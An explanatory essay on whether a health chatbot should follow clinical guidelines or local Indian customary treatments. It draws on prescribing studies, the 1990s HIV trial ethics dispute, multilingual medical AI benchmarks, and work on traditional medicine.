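# Whose Standard of Medical Advice Should a Health AI Follow When Local Norms and Clinical Guidelines Conflict?

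## The conflict between customary treatment and clinical guidelines

People ask health chatbots what to take for a cough, or whether a sick child needs a doctor. To answer, a chatbot must apply some standard of acceptable advice, and in many places clinical guidelines and customary treatment differ. A clinical guideline is a recommendation for care that a professional or public body publishes after reviewing the evidence and weighing benefits, harms and costs. Customary treatment is what doctors, pharmacists and patients in a place usually do and expect for a condition, whether or not evidence supports it. Researchers have documented the gap between the two in India in some detail.

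### Three patients

*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) describes three ordinary cases written with two practising physicians for a study of how people in Bangalore judge chatbot advice.

A man of 35 has a cough, a runny nose, a slight fever and aching muscles. He has a cold. The guideline treatment is rest, fluids and steam inhalation, with paracetamol if his temperature passes 100°F. The customary treatment adds a five-day course of antibiotics. Viruses cause nearly all colds, and antibiotics attack parts that only bacteria have. Penicillins stop bacteria from building their cell walls, azithromycin jams the bacterial ribosomes that make proteins, and ciprofloxacin disables enzymes that bacteria need to copy their DNA. A cold virus has no cell wall and no ribosomes. It reproduces inside the patient's own cells and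 uses their machinery, which the antibiotic leaves alone. The drug therefore has nothing to hit, though it can still cause diarrhoea or a rash. (Steam inhalation appears in both plans, although trials have found no consistent benefit from it. Even the guideline plan has a little custom in it.)

An eighteen-month-old child has passed six to eight large watery stools in a day, without fever. Both plans include oral rehydration salts (ORS), a cheap powder of glucose and salts that is dissolved in clean water. The guideline plan adds zinc for two weeks, while the customary plan adds an antidiarrhoeal medicine three times a day until the diarrhoea stops. The loss of water and salt is what endangers the child. A protein in the lining of the small intestine carries glucose and sodium into the body together, and water follows them. This protein mostly keeps working during an infection, so the child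 can absorb fluid while the diarrhoea continues. Zinc helps repair the gut lining and tends to shorten the illness, especially where children's diets contain little zinc.

Antimotility drugs such as loperamide slow the muscles of the bowel. The child passes fewer stools, which looks like recovery, but the drug replaces none of the lost fluid, and more can collect unseen in the bowel. In small children these drugs can also paralyse the gut, cause drowsiness and slow breathing. ORS, by contrast, protects the child but does not visibly stop the diarrhoea, so a parent can easily conclude that it has failed.

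A 20-year-old woman has had tension headaches on and off for three months, with no fever, vomiting or sensitivity to light. The guideline treatment is an oral painkiller when the pain is severe, along with regular meals and better sleep. The customary treatment is an injection of paracetamol, which is the same drug as in the tablet, although one of the Bangalore participants called an injection "a permanent solution". An injection can bring the drug into the blood sooner, which helps a patient who is vomiting or needs relief within minutes. The liver then clears the drug in the same way, so the relief lasts a few hours by either route. Neither form treats whatever causes the headaches to return.

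A guideline starts from a narrow question, such as whether children with watery diarrhoea should receive zinc. A panel collects the relevant trials, rates how reliable they are, and weighs the expected benefit against side effects and cost. This weighing takes judgement as well as evidence, since no trial can settle how much an hour of relief is worth against a rare harm. The World Health Organization (WHO), national ministries and specialist societies all publish guidelines, and India has its own. Farooqui, Mehta and Selvaraj (2019), in *Outpatient antibiotic prescription rate and pattern in the private sector in India*, point out that guidelines on antibiotics, including the Indian government's, rule them out for the common cold. The Indian practice of treating colds with antibiotics therefore departs from Indian guidelines as well as foreign ones.

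### How common the customary treatments are

Prescription records alone cannot show that an antibiotic was needless, because nobody knows for certain what the patient had. Sulis, Daniels and colleagues (2020), in *Antibiotic overuse in the primary health care setting*, avoided this problem by pooling studies that used standardised patients, who are people trained to present the same illness to different providers. In India, standardised patients made 4,798 clinic visits presenting conditions that do not call for antibiotics, and received antibiotics in 49.9% of them. The share was 59.4% when they described a child's diarrhoea and 19.2% for chest pain that suggested heart disease.

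None of those clinic visits involved a cold, so the evidence on colds comes from weaker sources. Chalotra, Khajuria and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern in the Antibiotic Prescribing Practices at Primary Health Settings in India*, combined eight studies and found that antibiotics were prescribed in 65% of primary-care visits. Results ranged from 36.7% in Puducherry to 98% in one study from north India, so the average means little. One of the eight studies, from public facilities in Haryana and Punjab, reported antibiotic prescriptions for 75% of upper respiratory infections and 80% of childhood diarrhoea. *Antibiotic Prescribing by Informal Healthcare Providers for Common Illnesses* reported a rate of 74% for common illnesses among informal providers, who treat patients without formal medical training.

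Raghunath and colleagues quote a higher number, 88%, but this is a different measure, the share of surveyed doctors who said they prescribe antibiotics for viral infections. It originally comes from a conference abstract from West Bengal and would include doctors who do this only occasionally.

Indians are not unusually heavy users of antibiotics. Farooqui and colleagues estimated 412 private-sector prescriptions per 1,000 people in India in 2013–14, compared with 555 in Britain and 957 in Italy. About a fifth of the Indian prescriptions were for acute upper respiratory infections, and another 4.6% were for the common cold. Unnecessary prescribing also occurs outside India. Sulis and colleagues cite an analysis from Ontario in which 52.6% of patients with acute bronchitis received an unnecessary antibiotic.

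The data on antidiarrhoeal drugs are weaker. The usual range, 18–62% of children with diarrhoea, comes from a 2016 study of private providers in Uttar Pradesh. As Raghunath and colleagues report it, the range combines antimotility drugs with antibiotics, so we cannot use it to estimate how many toddlers receive the drug in the second case.

The best-known figure on injections, that 61% of Indian outpatients receive one when only 5–10% need it, is poorly sourced. The reference that Raghunath and colleagues give for it leads to a 2009 news item in the Pune edition of the *Times of India* about a study in one state. Bhunia, Hutin and colleagues provide a better measurement in *Reducing Use of Injections Through Interactional Group Discussions* (2010). They counted prescriptions in rural government clinics in one district of West Bengal in 2007 and found that about 22% included an injection.

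A national survey had produced larger totals. The Rajya Sabha's *Joint study by AIIMS and World Bank* (2004) records India's health minister telling the upper house of Parliament that the survey's draft results showed about 3 billion injections a year, 70% of them in the private sector, and three to six per person. Those numbers do not quite fit together, since 3 billion injections among more than a billion people is fewer than three each. A month later, a news agency report in The Himalayan Times, *63 pc injections made in India unsafe* (2005), gave the total as 3 to 6 billion, which does fit the per-person range. The minister added that 90% of injections were avoidable, but as his own remark, not as one of the survey's findings. The McMaster Textbook of Internal Medicine's *Injections of Drugs and Other Substances* gives a later figure of 2.9 injections per person a year, about half of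 them for symptoms like fever, cough or diarrhoea.

Some Indian hospitals prescribe very differently. *Prescription Audit in Outpatient Pharmacy of a Tertiary Care Referral Hospital* (Verma, Vinayagam and colleagues, 2025) found injections in 7 of 607 prescriptions and antibiotics in about a fifth at a large public hospital in Haryana in 2024, both no higher than the WHO's recommended levels. None of these sources reports injections for headache separately. The evidence supports calling the three treatments common in many Indian clinics, but not assuming that any given Indian patient has received or expects them.

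### How the custom arises

Colds clear up within a week or two without treatment, most viral diarrhoea ends within days, and a tension headache usually fades in hours. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so they usually improve soon after taking whatever they are given, and they credit the drug. They cannot correct this mistake from personal experience, because they never see how the same illness would have gone without the drug. Doctors make the same mistake when patients come back well. "My doctor always gives antibiotics for fever," one Bangalore participant said, and took this as proof that fever requires them.

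Evidence is mixed on whether providers depart from guidelines out of ignorance. In the Indian clinics that Sulis and colleagues studied, providers with a medical degree were 55% more likely than those without one to give an unnecessary antibiotic, after adjustment for setting and type of case. Most providers know that ORS is the right treatment for a child's diarrhoea, but many do not prescribe it.

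*What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with more than 2,000 providers in 253 towns in Karnataka and Bihar. Actors told providers about a two-year-old with diarrhoea. Some asked for ORS, some asked for antibiotics, and some expressed no preference. Some of those with no preference said they would buy the medicine elsewhere, so the provider would not profit from the choice. The researchers also gave providers in half the towns a six-week supply of ORS.

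When the actor expressed no preference, 28% of providers prescribed or dispensed ORS; when the actor asked for it, 55% did. Providers believed, on average, that 18% of their patients wanted ORS, but in household surveys patients preferred it more often than any other treatment. Wagner and colleagues estimate that this misperception accounts for 42% of the failure to prescribe ORS, lack of stock for 6% and profit for 5%. Nearly half of the failure remains unexplained, and the trial estimated why providers prescribe too little ORS, not why they prescribe too many antibiotics. Still, it shows that a custom can persist partly because providers are wrong about what their patients want.

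Bhunia and colleagues found something similar with injections. They randomly assigned 72 government doctors either to carry on as usual or to meet community members. In earlier projects of this kind, community members had usually told doctors that they did not prefer injections. Two months later, the share of prescriptions with an injection had fallen from 23% to 7% among doctors who attended the meetings, and from 21% to 16% among the others. Much of the fall in the comparison group came from doctors who shared a clinic with an attendee. The researchers measured the effect only once, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

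Some patients do want the customary drug, and they can often buy it without seeing a doctor. In *Antibiotic-Dispensing Patterns and Awareness of Anti-microbial Resistance Among the Community Pharmacists*, 78% of 389 pharmacies in Andhra Pradesh reported selling antibiotics without a prescription, including for colds. *Over-the-Counter Sale of Antibiotics in India* describes the same practice, based on interviews with pharmacists and informal sellers in Haryana and Telangana. Results from test purchases are more mixed. Sulis and colleagues report that actors obtained antibiotics in 26.6% of pharmacy visits in Mumbai, Delhi and Patna, where they presented possible or confirmed tuberculosis, and in 3.6% of visits in Udupi district, where they presented colds, diarrhoea and fever. The two rates can't be compared directly because the complaints differed. Profit also seems to matter more in over-the-counter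 sales. In the diarrhoea trial, removing the profit incentive made no difference to ORS provision on average but raised it by 9 percentage points at pharmacies.

Lack of time also encourages unnecessary prescriptions. A doctor can write a prescription faster than they can explain why the patient does not need one, and without a quick test for bacterial infection, prescribing also feels safer. Patients then come to expect brevity. One Bangalore participant remarked that doctors in India "have no time to tell about alternative options", and liked the chatbot that answered him just as briefly.

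### Where a health AI gets its standard

A language model acquires its medical standard at more than one stage of training. It first learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of writing, which includes guidelines and journal articles but also advertisements for medicines and forum posts by people who believe that an antibiotic cured their cold. People then compare possible answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Raters with medical training will probably favour answers that recommend rest and fluids for the man with the cold, but raters who expect a visit to the doctor to end in a prescription might not.

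Many developers also write rules for how the model should behave, such as when to send a user to emergency care, and train the model to follow them. The deployer, the organisation that puts the developer's model into a product, can then add instructions. A health ministry might tell the model to follow the national guidelines, and a clinic chain might tell it to recommend the treatments its clinics offer. Finally, a product can retrieve guidelines by searching a store of approved documents for passages relevant to the user's question and giving them to the model to use in its answer.

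According to Raghunath and colleagues, developers usually give a chatbot medical knowledge by having it retrieve from collections of formal guidelines or by training it further on them. Developers then often cite high scores on medical licensing exams as evidence that this worked. These exams can show that a chatbot is able to give the guideline answer, but not that a mother in Bihar will act on it.

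These influences can conflict. If a clinic chain's instructions favour injections but the retrieved guideline recommends tablets, the advice the woman with headaches reads will depend on which of the two the developer trained the model to put first. People make that choice at several points, and some may not realise that they are choosing a medical standard.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Disputes over whose standard to use often depend on what "legitimate" means, and the word has two meanings here. Accepted legitimacy means that people regard a piece of advice, or its source, as proper and worth following, which a survey can measure. Justified legitimacy means that the advice, or the body that sets its standard, deserves to be followed, a claim that needs an argument from evidence, expertise, consent or lawful authority. A village practitioner with no degree may have a great deal of accepted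 legitimacy, while a guideline panel may have a strong claim to justified legitimacy but no accepted legitimacy among the patients its advice concerns. Raghunath and colleagues use "legitimacy" in the accepted sense.

Neither local custom nor clinical guidelines alone can settle what a health AI should advise. Even well-supported advice doesn't help patients if nobody follows it, and antibiotics don't work against viruses even where people commonly take them for viral infections. The advice also affects people other than the one asking, because unnecessary antibiotics breed resistant bacteria and reused needles spread hepatitis and HIV.

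A health AI could handle this conflict in four ways, each of which has serious support. It could apply one evidence-based standard everywhere, so that the man with the cold gets the same advice in Bangalore as in Boston. It could let patients and their communities decide what counts as good care, which might mean offering the woman her injection. It could defer to the medical authorities of the user's country, so that its advice varies where national guidelines differ. Or it could keep to the guideline treatment and explain it in local terms, by naming the remedy the user probably expects and saying why the guideline treatment is better.

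## The view that one evidence-based standard should apply everywhere

Under the consistency view, the same medical question should get the same answer in every language and culture. A chatbot that followed it would tell the man with the cold to rest and drink fluids whether he wrote in Kannada or English, even if he expected antibiotics.

This view doesn't require giving everyone identical advice. A careful doctor asks about age, allergies, pregnancy and whether malaria is common nearby, because these facts change what a treatment will do or which illness the patient probably has. A single standard allows treatment to vary for these reasons, but not merely because the patient believes in a different treatment.

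### The case for a single standard

A drug's effect on the body depends on chemistry and physiology, and the patient's opinion of it usually makes little difference. Azithromycin does nothing for a cold, even if the patient firmly believes in it. Expectation does affect some symptoms, especially pain. In trials of migraine drugs, patients reported somewhat more relief from dummy injections than from dummy tablets, so the woman with tension headaches may really feel better after her injection. But belief cannot replace the water a toddler loses through diarrhoea, and injections carry risks that tablets do not.

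Patients also have their own reason to prefer the effective treatment. The man with the cold wants antibiotics because he thinks they will help him get well. If the chatbot recommends them, he gets what he asked for, but it won't help him recover. This argument applies only to people whose aim is to recover. A patient who refuses a capsule because it contains pork gelatine may already know how well the drug works, and more evidence about its effects gives her no reason to change her mind.

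The strongest moral argument for the view is fairness. Suppose that, for the same illness, a chatbot recommended rest and fluids to an office worker who wrote in fluent English, but antibiotics to a labourer who wrote in Kannada, because labourers in that city usually expect them. The labourer would pay for a useless drug and risk its side effects. His faith in antibiotics probably comes from what doctors have told him and how little science he learned at school, so the chatbot would be giving him worse advice because he was already disadvantaged.

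Some tests for bias in language models rely on the same idea. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which researchers add a patient's gender or ethnicity to a question where it should not matter, and count any change in the answer as a fault. But the fairness argument depends on one treatment being better for both men, which is true of colds but not of every medical choice.

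### How medical benchmarks build the view in

Language-model researchers have mostly adopted the consistency view without arguing for it. Few medical benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with approved answers) exist outside English and a handful of other languages, so researchers usually translate an existing one and keep its answers.

Two of the benchmarks that Bui and colleagues discuss, MedExpQA and CasiMedicos, extend a Spanish medical licensing exam into four languages and keep the Spanish doctors' answers, without consulting doctors from other countries. XMedBench does offer a justification, that medical knowledge may be largely independent of language, but only its Hindi and Arabic questions are translated. Its questions in four other languages come from local material, on the grounds that local medical knowledge could add something.

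XLingHealth is an early example. Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023) created it in *Better to Ask in English* by translating three English collections of health questions and expert answers into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. The answers in one collection came from platforms associated with the US National Institutes of Health. The researchers put the questions to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and then had the same model compare its answers with the experts'. On the largest collection, of 1,134 questions, it classed 3 English answers and 47 Hindi answers as contradicting the experts'. On 690 questions about medicines, the counts were 5 in English and 51 in Hindi.

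A model that marks its own work is a doubtful judge, and the researchers could recruit only one medical expert to check the Hindi labels, who agreed with about 84% of them. Still, poor Hindi explains a tenfold rise in contradictions far better than Indian medical custom does. For a bilingual user of GPT-3.5 in 2023, the advice in the paper's title was sensible. (When Jin and colleagues measure "consistency", they mean something else, the similarity of ten answers to one question in one language.)

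Later work has found a much smaller gap in the best models. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,000 examples in each of nine languages. On multiple-choice and logical-inference questions, the five proprietary models scored 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more digital text. The gap was 13.6 to 20.8 points for the three models with special medical training and 26.8 points for one open model.

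Translation errors account for some of the uncertainty in these scores. Two bilingual medical experts checked each translated item in HealMed, and their corrections shifted accuracy by an average of about 4 to 6 points in the three lower-resource languages, which is roughly the size of the whole gap for the best models. The experts compared each translation with the English but were not asked to judge whether a doctor in Thailand or South Africa would give a different answer.

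*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between models on questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa. The researchers scored answers from 2 for correct to −1 for harmful. The average score of five small models that run on ordinary computers fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, while a frontier model's score fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. One question came from a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months and asked whether to stop a six-month treatment early, which would encourage drug resistance.

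The study used only 12 questions in each language, and the two raters disagreed about harm in 22 of 128 answers. The study is still relevant to the fairness argument, because people with poor internet access are more likely to depend on small local models. A Hausa speaker can get worse advice without anyone intending it. The researchers also marked every answer against Nigerian national guidelines, which shows that a single standard across languages need not be an American one.

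Some differences in how models answer in different languages are hard to defend as cultural adaptation. Bui and colleagues report that Xu and Hu (2026) found two models more likely to underestimate the severity of depression, and to give stigmatising answers, when prompted in Chinese than in English.

Other differences are ambiguous. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (2025) compared answers in English, German, Turkish and Chinese, and found inconsistencies in about 72% of answers that referred to guidelines and evidence. Some of these may be mistakes, and others may reflect differences between national guidelines. A benchmark with one approved answer per question counts both kinds as errors.

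Comparisons between languages also depend on who marks the answers. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), two models answered 30 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, in six languages. Both scored lowest in English. But GPT-5.5 marked the English answers and human experts marked the others, so the result is weak evidence on whether English users got worse advice.

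All this research measures how well a model reproduces an approved answer from one language in another. It cannot show that the approved answer is right everywhere, because the researchers assume that it is. Bui and colleagues found no study of whether users fare better with uniform or adapted answers. They also found no benchmark that separates questions with one answer everywhere, such as how a drug works, from questions whose answer may depend on the country.

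### The dispute over HIV trials

Medical researchers had a similar argument in the 1990s about how to treat people in trials. In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that zidovudine (AZT) cut the transmission of HIV from mother to child by about two-thirds. Women took the drug during pregnancy and labour, and their babies took it for six weeks after birth. Poorer countries could not afford this long course, so researchers there began to test shorter ones. Most of these trials compared the short course with a placebo.

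Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American consumer group Public Citizen, argued in 1997 that the trials were unethical and that researchers should compare the short course with a treatment already known to work. In a letter, Public Citizen pointed out that both US-funded trials in the United States gave all the women AZT or another effective drug, while only one of 16 trials in developing countries gave AZT to every group. Public Citizen called this a "dangerous double standard".

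Angell (1997), in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, also argued for a single standard. She held that researchers may use a placebo only when there is no known effective treatment. Otherwise, she argued, the comparison group must get the best known treatment, as the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, then required. If sponsors could substitute the "local" treatment for the "best" one, she argued, they could run studies on poor people abroad that they could never run at home.

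Angell compared the argument for the trials with the one once made for the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed 412 poor black men with untreated syphilis from 1932 to 1972, even after penicillin became widely available. Defenders of Tuskegee had also said that the men would probably have gone untreated anyway.

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who directed the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), defended the trials, which their agencies sponsored. They appealed to the local standard of care, under which pregnant women in these countries received no drug against transmission. In their 1997 article *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries*, they argued that a placebo group shows definitively whether a treatment works in the place under study.

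If a trial had compared the short course with the long one and found it less effective, a health ministry that could afford only the short course might still not have known whether it was better than nothing. According to *A new look at international research ethics*, some commentators went further and associated the criticisms with imperialistic attitudes.

In Thailand, a placebo-controlled trial showed that a short course of AZT cut transmission by about half. The trials' results were useful for later patients, but they didn't help the babies in the placebo groups who caught HIV that AZT would have prevented.

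Today's codes keep the critics' principle but allow exceptions. The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one. They may use a placebo instead only for compelling scientific reasons, and only if participants face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) sets a similar rule in its *International ethical guidelines for health-related research involving humans* (2016). Researchers may withhold an established effective treatment from the comparison group only for compelling scientific reasons, and only if the risk is no more than a minor increase above minimal risk, a limit that a baby's risk of HIV infection far exceeds.

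The argument returned in 2026 over a hepatitis B vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau that the US CDC funded, according to CIDRAP's *CDC awards $1.6 million for hepatitis B vaccine study*. Researchers planned to vaccinate half of 14,000 newborns and withhold the vaccine from the rest, although the WHO recommends it and nearly one person in five in the country has the disease. Retraction Watch's *The CDC hepatitis B study is unethical and must never be published* (2026) cited the Declaration of Helsinki against the study. The government cancelled the trial after international criticism, according to allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Cancels Controversial Newborn Vaccine Trial* (2026).

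This history supports the consistency view only in part, because giving advice differs from doing research. Researchers decide what participants receive and take on a duty to them by enrolling them. A chatbot doesn't dispense drugs, and its users can ignore its advice. The women in the AZT trials went without the drug because their countries were poor, whereas many patients in Bangalore want an antibiotic or an injection because they believe it works. The customary treatment there often involves more medicine than the guideline recommends, and costs more.

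Customary advice is harder to defend than the trials were. Varmus and Satcher's best argument for the trials was that a placebo group would produce knowledge that helped other poor women, but a chatbot that recommends antibiotics for colds produces no such knowledge.

### Evidence from rich countries

Clinical guidelines rely largely on trials, most of which took place in rich countries. A treatment that works in Boston might work less well, or do harm, where patients are malnourished, carry other infections or cannot reach intensive care. If so, a universal standard based on these trials may describe what works for only a minority of the world's patients.

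Angell replied that populations sometimes differ in relevant ways, but that without specific evidence of a difference, it is safest to assume people everywhere will respond similarly to the same treatment. This is a reasonable starting point, and it is hard to dispute in two of the Bangalore cases, since cold viruses and paracetamol work the same way in India as elsewhere. In the third case, the objection is historically wrong, because researchers developed oral rehydration largely in Dhaka and Calcutta, and much of the evidence for zinc also comes from South Asia.

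However, her starting point can fail. Doctors in rich countries long treated children in shock with large, fast infusions of fluid, and international guidelines recommended this. In 2011 the FEAST trial tested the treatment in hospitals in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, among children with severe fever and poor circulation. About 10.5% of those who received the infusions died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3% of those who did not. A chatbot that followed the earlier guidelines in those hospitals would have given dangerous advice.

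A better trial revealed the error, which local expectation had not exposed. A parent who wanted a drip for a child would have been wrong for the same reason as the guideline. The example therefore supports using local evidence, which is compatible with a single standard, but it does not support following local custom as such.

It also supports more openness about uncertainty. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, object that developers treat guidelines as ground truth, although these "often mask both uncertainty and heterogeneity" (differences in how patients respond). They want developers to train and test models on records of what happened to real patients after treatment. Those records could reveal where a guideline fails, but the original bias would remain if they came mainly from well-equipped hospitals. Until better data exist, a chatbot can at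 least tell users when the evidence comes from patients unlike them.

### Treatments that people cannot get or afford

A guideline may also recommend a drug that the local pharmacy does not stock, a scan at a hospital a day's journey away, or a course of treatment that costs more than a family earns in a month. A chatbot that only repeats the guideline may leave the user to choose the next step alone.

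This problem mostly doesn't affect the three Bangalore cases. Rest costs less than antibiotics, a tablet usually costs less than an injection, and ORS is cheap. Lack of stock explained only a small part of the failure to prescribe ORS in Karnataka and Bihar. Cost and distance matter much more in cancer care or surgery.

Defenders of a single standard can answer that doctors can use evidence to rank treatments, not only to identify the best one. Once trials had shown that the short course of AZT worked, a doctor who could not obtain the long course had good evidence for recommending the short one. A chatbot can likewise recommend the best treatment available to the user. Defenders who give this answer concede that the recommended treatment may vary from place to place, but because of what people can obtain rather than what they expect.

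A chatbot that makes this concession has to disclose it. If it guessed from someone's language or spelling that they were poor, and offered the second-best treatment without saying so, it would recreate the double standard that the consistency view is supposed to prevent. It should name the better treatment, explain why it may be out of reach, and then give the best alternative. Some families will find the money or make the journey, and others can ask a charity or a public hospital for help, but only if they know the treatment exists.

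## The view that patients and their communities should set the standard

Patients take the drugs, usually pay for them, and live with the results, so some people conclude that patients or their communities should decide what counts as good care. This is a strong form of the adaptation view, which holds that the right answer to a medical question may differ with the user's culture or setting. A health AI that followed it would practise content adaptation, which means changing the recommended treatment to suit local norms or conditions. It might recommend an injection to the woman with tension headaches because she and her neighbours regard injections as proper treatment.

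A patient and her community don't always agree, so it matters which of them sets the standard. Most of the moral arguments favour the patient, but much of the AI research is about the customs of whole countries.

### Autonomy and what patients know

Adults have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies, which philosophers call bodily autonomy. They have this right even if they are poor judges of medicine. In English law, an adult who can understand the decision may refuse an operation for a bad reason or for no reason, even if he will die without it. A surgeon who operates anyway commits a battery, however well the operation goes.

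Patients also know things about their own lives that a guideline panel cannot. A panel weighs benefits and harms for a typical patient, but a painkiller that causes drowsiness may suit a retired teacher and make a bus driver lose his job.

In *Culture, Illness, and Care*, Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good (1978) argued that doctors often misunderstand what patients come to them for. They distinguished disease, a malfunction of the body or mind, from illness, a person's experience of being unwell. Doctors mostly look for disease, but about half of visits to doctors in the United States were for complaints with no identifiable biological cause. People also managed an estimated 70–90% of episodes of sickness without seeing a professional.

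People interpret sickness through what anthropologists call an explanatory model, a set of ideas about what caused it, how serious it is and what treatment should do. In *Patients and Healers*, Kleinman applied the term to the ideas of everyone involved in a patient's care, including doctors.

One case in the 1978 article involved a 60-year-old woman who was recovering from heart failure in a Boston hospital. She kept making herself vomit and urinating in her bed, and the staff asked for a psychiatrist. When someone finally asked her why, she explained that her doctors had told her she had "water in the lungs" and she was trying to drain it. She was the wife and daughter of plumbers, and she thought that two pipes ran from her chest, one to her mouth and one to her urethra. Her behaviour was a sensible response to what she believed, and the staff could have found this out by asking.

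Kleinman also studied traditional healers in Taiwan. He followed up 12 patients from one shrine, and 10 of them said the treatment had worked. One of the 10 had no change in symptoms and another had become significantly worse, yet both reported feeling better. The two patients who called the treatment a failure were the only ones with severe acute disorders (a kidney infection and major depression).

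Twelve patients are too few to show how often healers succeed. But the results suggest that people value a healer who listens and gives them an explanation, and that a satisfied patient may still need a doctor. Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good wanted doctors to ask patients about their own explanations and then negotiate a treatment, but they did not conclude that doctors should adopt those explanations.

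The philosophers Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd made a related argument in *Epistemic injustice in healthcare* (2014). Epistemic injustice is Miranda Fricker's term for wronging someone as a person who knows things. One form is believing someone less because of prejudice. Carel and Kidd argued that ill people are especially vulnerable to this because others tend to assume they are confused or too emotional to be reliable. Another form occurs when people lack shared concepts for describing what happens to them, as women did before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Carel and Kidd thought that many experiences of illness are hard to communicate for the same reason.

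Language models could make this worse. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,800 AI training datasets in which African and South American creators supplied less than 0.2% of the material. It adds that much of the available text about marginalised groups comes from outsiders. A model trained on such data may misinterpret an Andean villager's description of her symptoms.

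This argument is convincing about things the patient is in a good position to know, such as where it hurts, whether the last drug made her sick and whether she can afford another. It doesn't extend to whether azithromycin works against a cold virus, because patients don't learn that from being ill. A doctor who rejects a patient's theory about antibiotics does her no injustice, as long as he listens to her and has good evidence.

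### What an injection or a prescription means

Anthropologists have also asked why people value particular treatments so highly. Anne Reeler, who reviewed studies of injections for the WHO's *Bulletin* in 2000, looked for explanations in local ideas about healing and in relations between patients and providers. People also value injections partly because they have seen them work. In the 1950s, mass campaigns treated yaws, a disfiguring infection of the skin and bones, with a single injection of penicillin, and sores that had lasted for months healed quickly. People who saw this had good reason to trust injections, although it was not evidence that an injection would help a headache.

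An injection also feels like serious treatment because it hurts, it goes straight into the body, and another person has to give it. In *Social Lives of Medicines* (2002), Susan Reynolds Whyte, Sjaak van der Geest and Anita Hardon argue that medicines matter to people partly because they are physical things. A pill turns a vague complaint into something a person can act on, and she can take the pill home and share it. The book also describes prescribing as communication. A prescription shows the patient that the doctor has taken her complaint seriously, and it can convince her family and employer too.

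This helps explain why guideline advice can disappoint patients. If a woman has had headaches for three months and a chatbot tells her to sleep more and eat regular meals, she may think it has dismissed her. The chatbot could meet part of this need in other ways, by asking how the headaches affect her work, explaining why they are probably not dangerous, and listing the symptoms that would mean she should see a doctor.

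But explaining why people want injections does not justify giving them. A doctor who injects paracetamol to show concern could show it in other ways, without the risk of infection. Patients also don't all attach the same meaning to an injection, and some would rather avoid one.

### Traditional medicine

People in many societies use several systems of healing, a practice called medical pluralism. A family in Bangalore might go to a hospital for a broken arm and to an Ayurvedic practitioner for indigestion. Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good describe another Boston patient, a Cantonese-speaking man of 33 with insomnia, dizziness and weight loss, which he blamed on "wind" and a lack of blood. He took Chinese herbs throughout his treatment and accepted psychiatric care only when the hospital agreed to give him medication. His symptoms disappeared on antidepressants. He thanked the psychiatrist but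 thought that the drugs might work against wind, or that combining them with the herbs had cured him.

His case gives a practical reason to take other systems of healing seriously. Herbs can interact with drugs, and patients may not tell a doctor about them if they expect scorn. Patients are more likely to tell a chatbot what they are taking if it asks about herbs without disapproval. It is also hard to tell from his case what his community's standard was. Friends told him Western medicine could not help, yet he went to a Western hospital and hid the psychiatric care from them.

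Governments have endorsed traditional medicine within limits. In 2025 the WHO's member states adopted a traditional medicine strategy for 2025–2034, which calls for more research, for regulation, and for health systems to include traditional practices that are safe and effective. Under the strategy, traditional remedies can become part of official health care, but they have to meet a standard of evidence first.

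Supporters of this view often point to how widely people use traditional medicine. *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common estimate that roughly 80% of Africans rely on herbal medicine for primary care. Survey evidence casts doubt on that figure. In a 2016 analysis of a WHO survey of mostly older adults, Oyebode and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of respondents in Ghana and in South Africa named traditional medicine as their most frequent source of care. The survey may have missed herbs that people prepare at home, but using herbs occasionally is different from relying on them for primary care.

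### AI research that favours local standards

Some AI researchers argue that models and benchmarks treat Western practice as correct everywhere. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025), a study of a chatbot that gave Indian women information about sexual and reproductive health, provides a good example. According to Bui and colleagues, the researchers scored the chatbot's answers with HealthBench. The benchmark penalised dietary advice suited to India because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States, and rejected breastfeeding advice that left out US federal law. Neither the list nor the law is useful to Indian women. But these were mistakes about the women's circumstances, and a defender of a single evidence-based standard would also want to correct them.

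*Africa Health Check* tests whether models are more likely to name a herbal remedy or a Western drug as a treatment. Nimo and colleagues collected more than 100 herbal remedies from ten African countries. They kept only those for which they found published evidence that the remedy was safe and worked about as well as an established Western drug. They then described a patient to three small medical models and compared how probable each model rated the herb and the drug as the next words. One model gave the drug the higher probability in about 73% of pairs, and the other two did so in about 80%.

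If the herb and the drug work equally well, a strong preference for the drug looks like bias, but a model may give the drug's name a higher probability simply because the name appears more often in its training text. The researchers also tried telling the models what role to play, which reduced one model's preference for the drug to about 63% but strengthened another's.

The researchers also gave multiple-choice questions to five models, including two much larger ones. Each question described a patient, asked for the most suitable traditional herbal plant, and offered two herbs and two Western drugs. The models chose the right herb in 48–52% of cases and the wrong herb in 37–49%. They usually chose a herb rather than a drug, but were not much better than chance at choosing between the two herbs.

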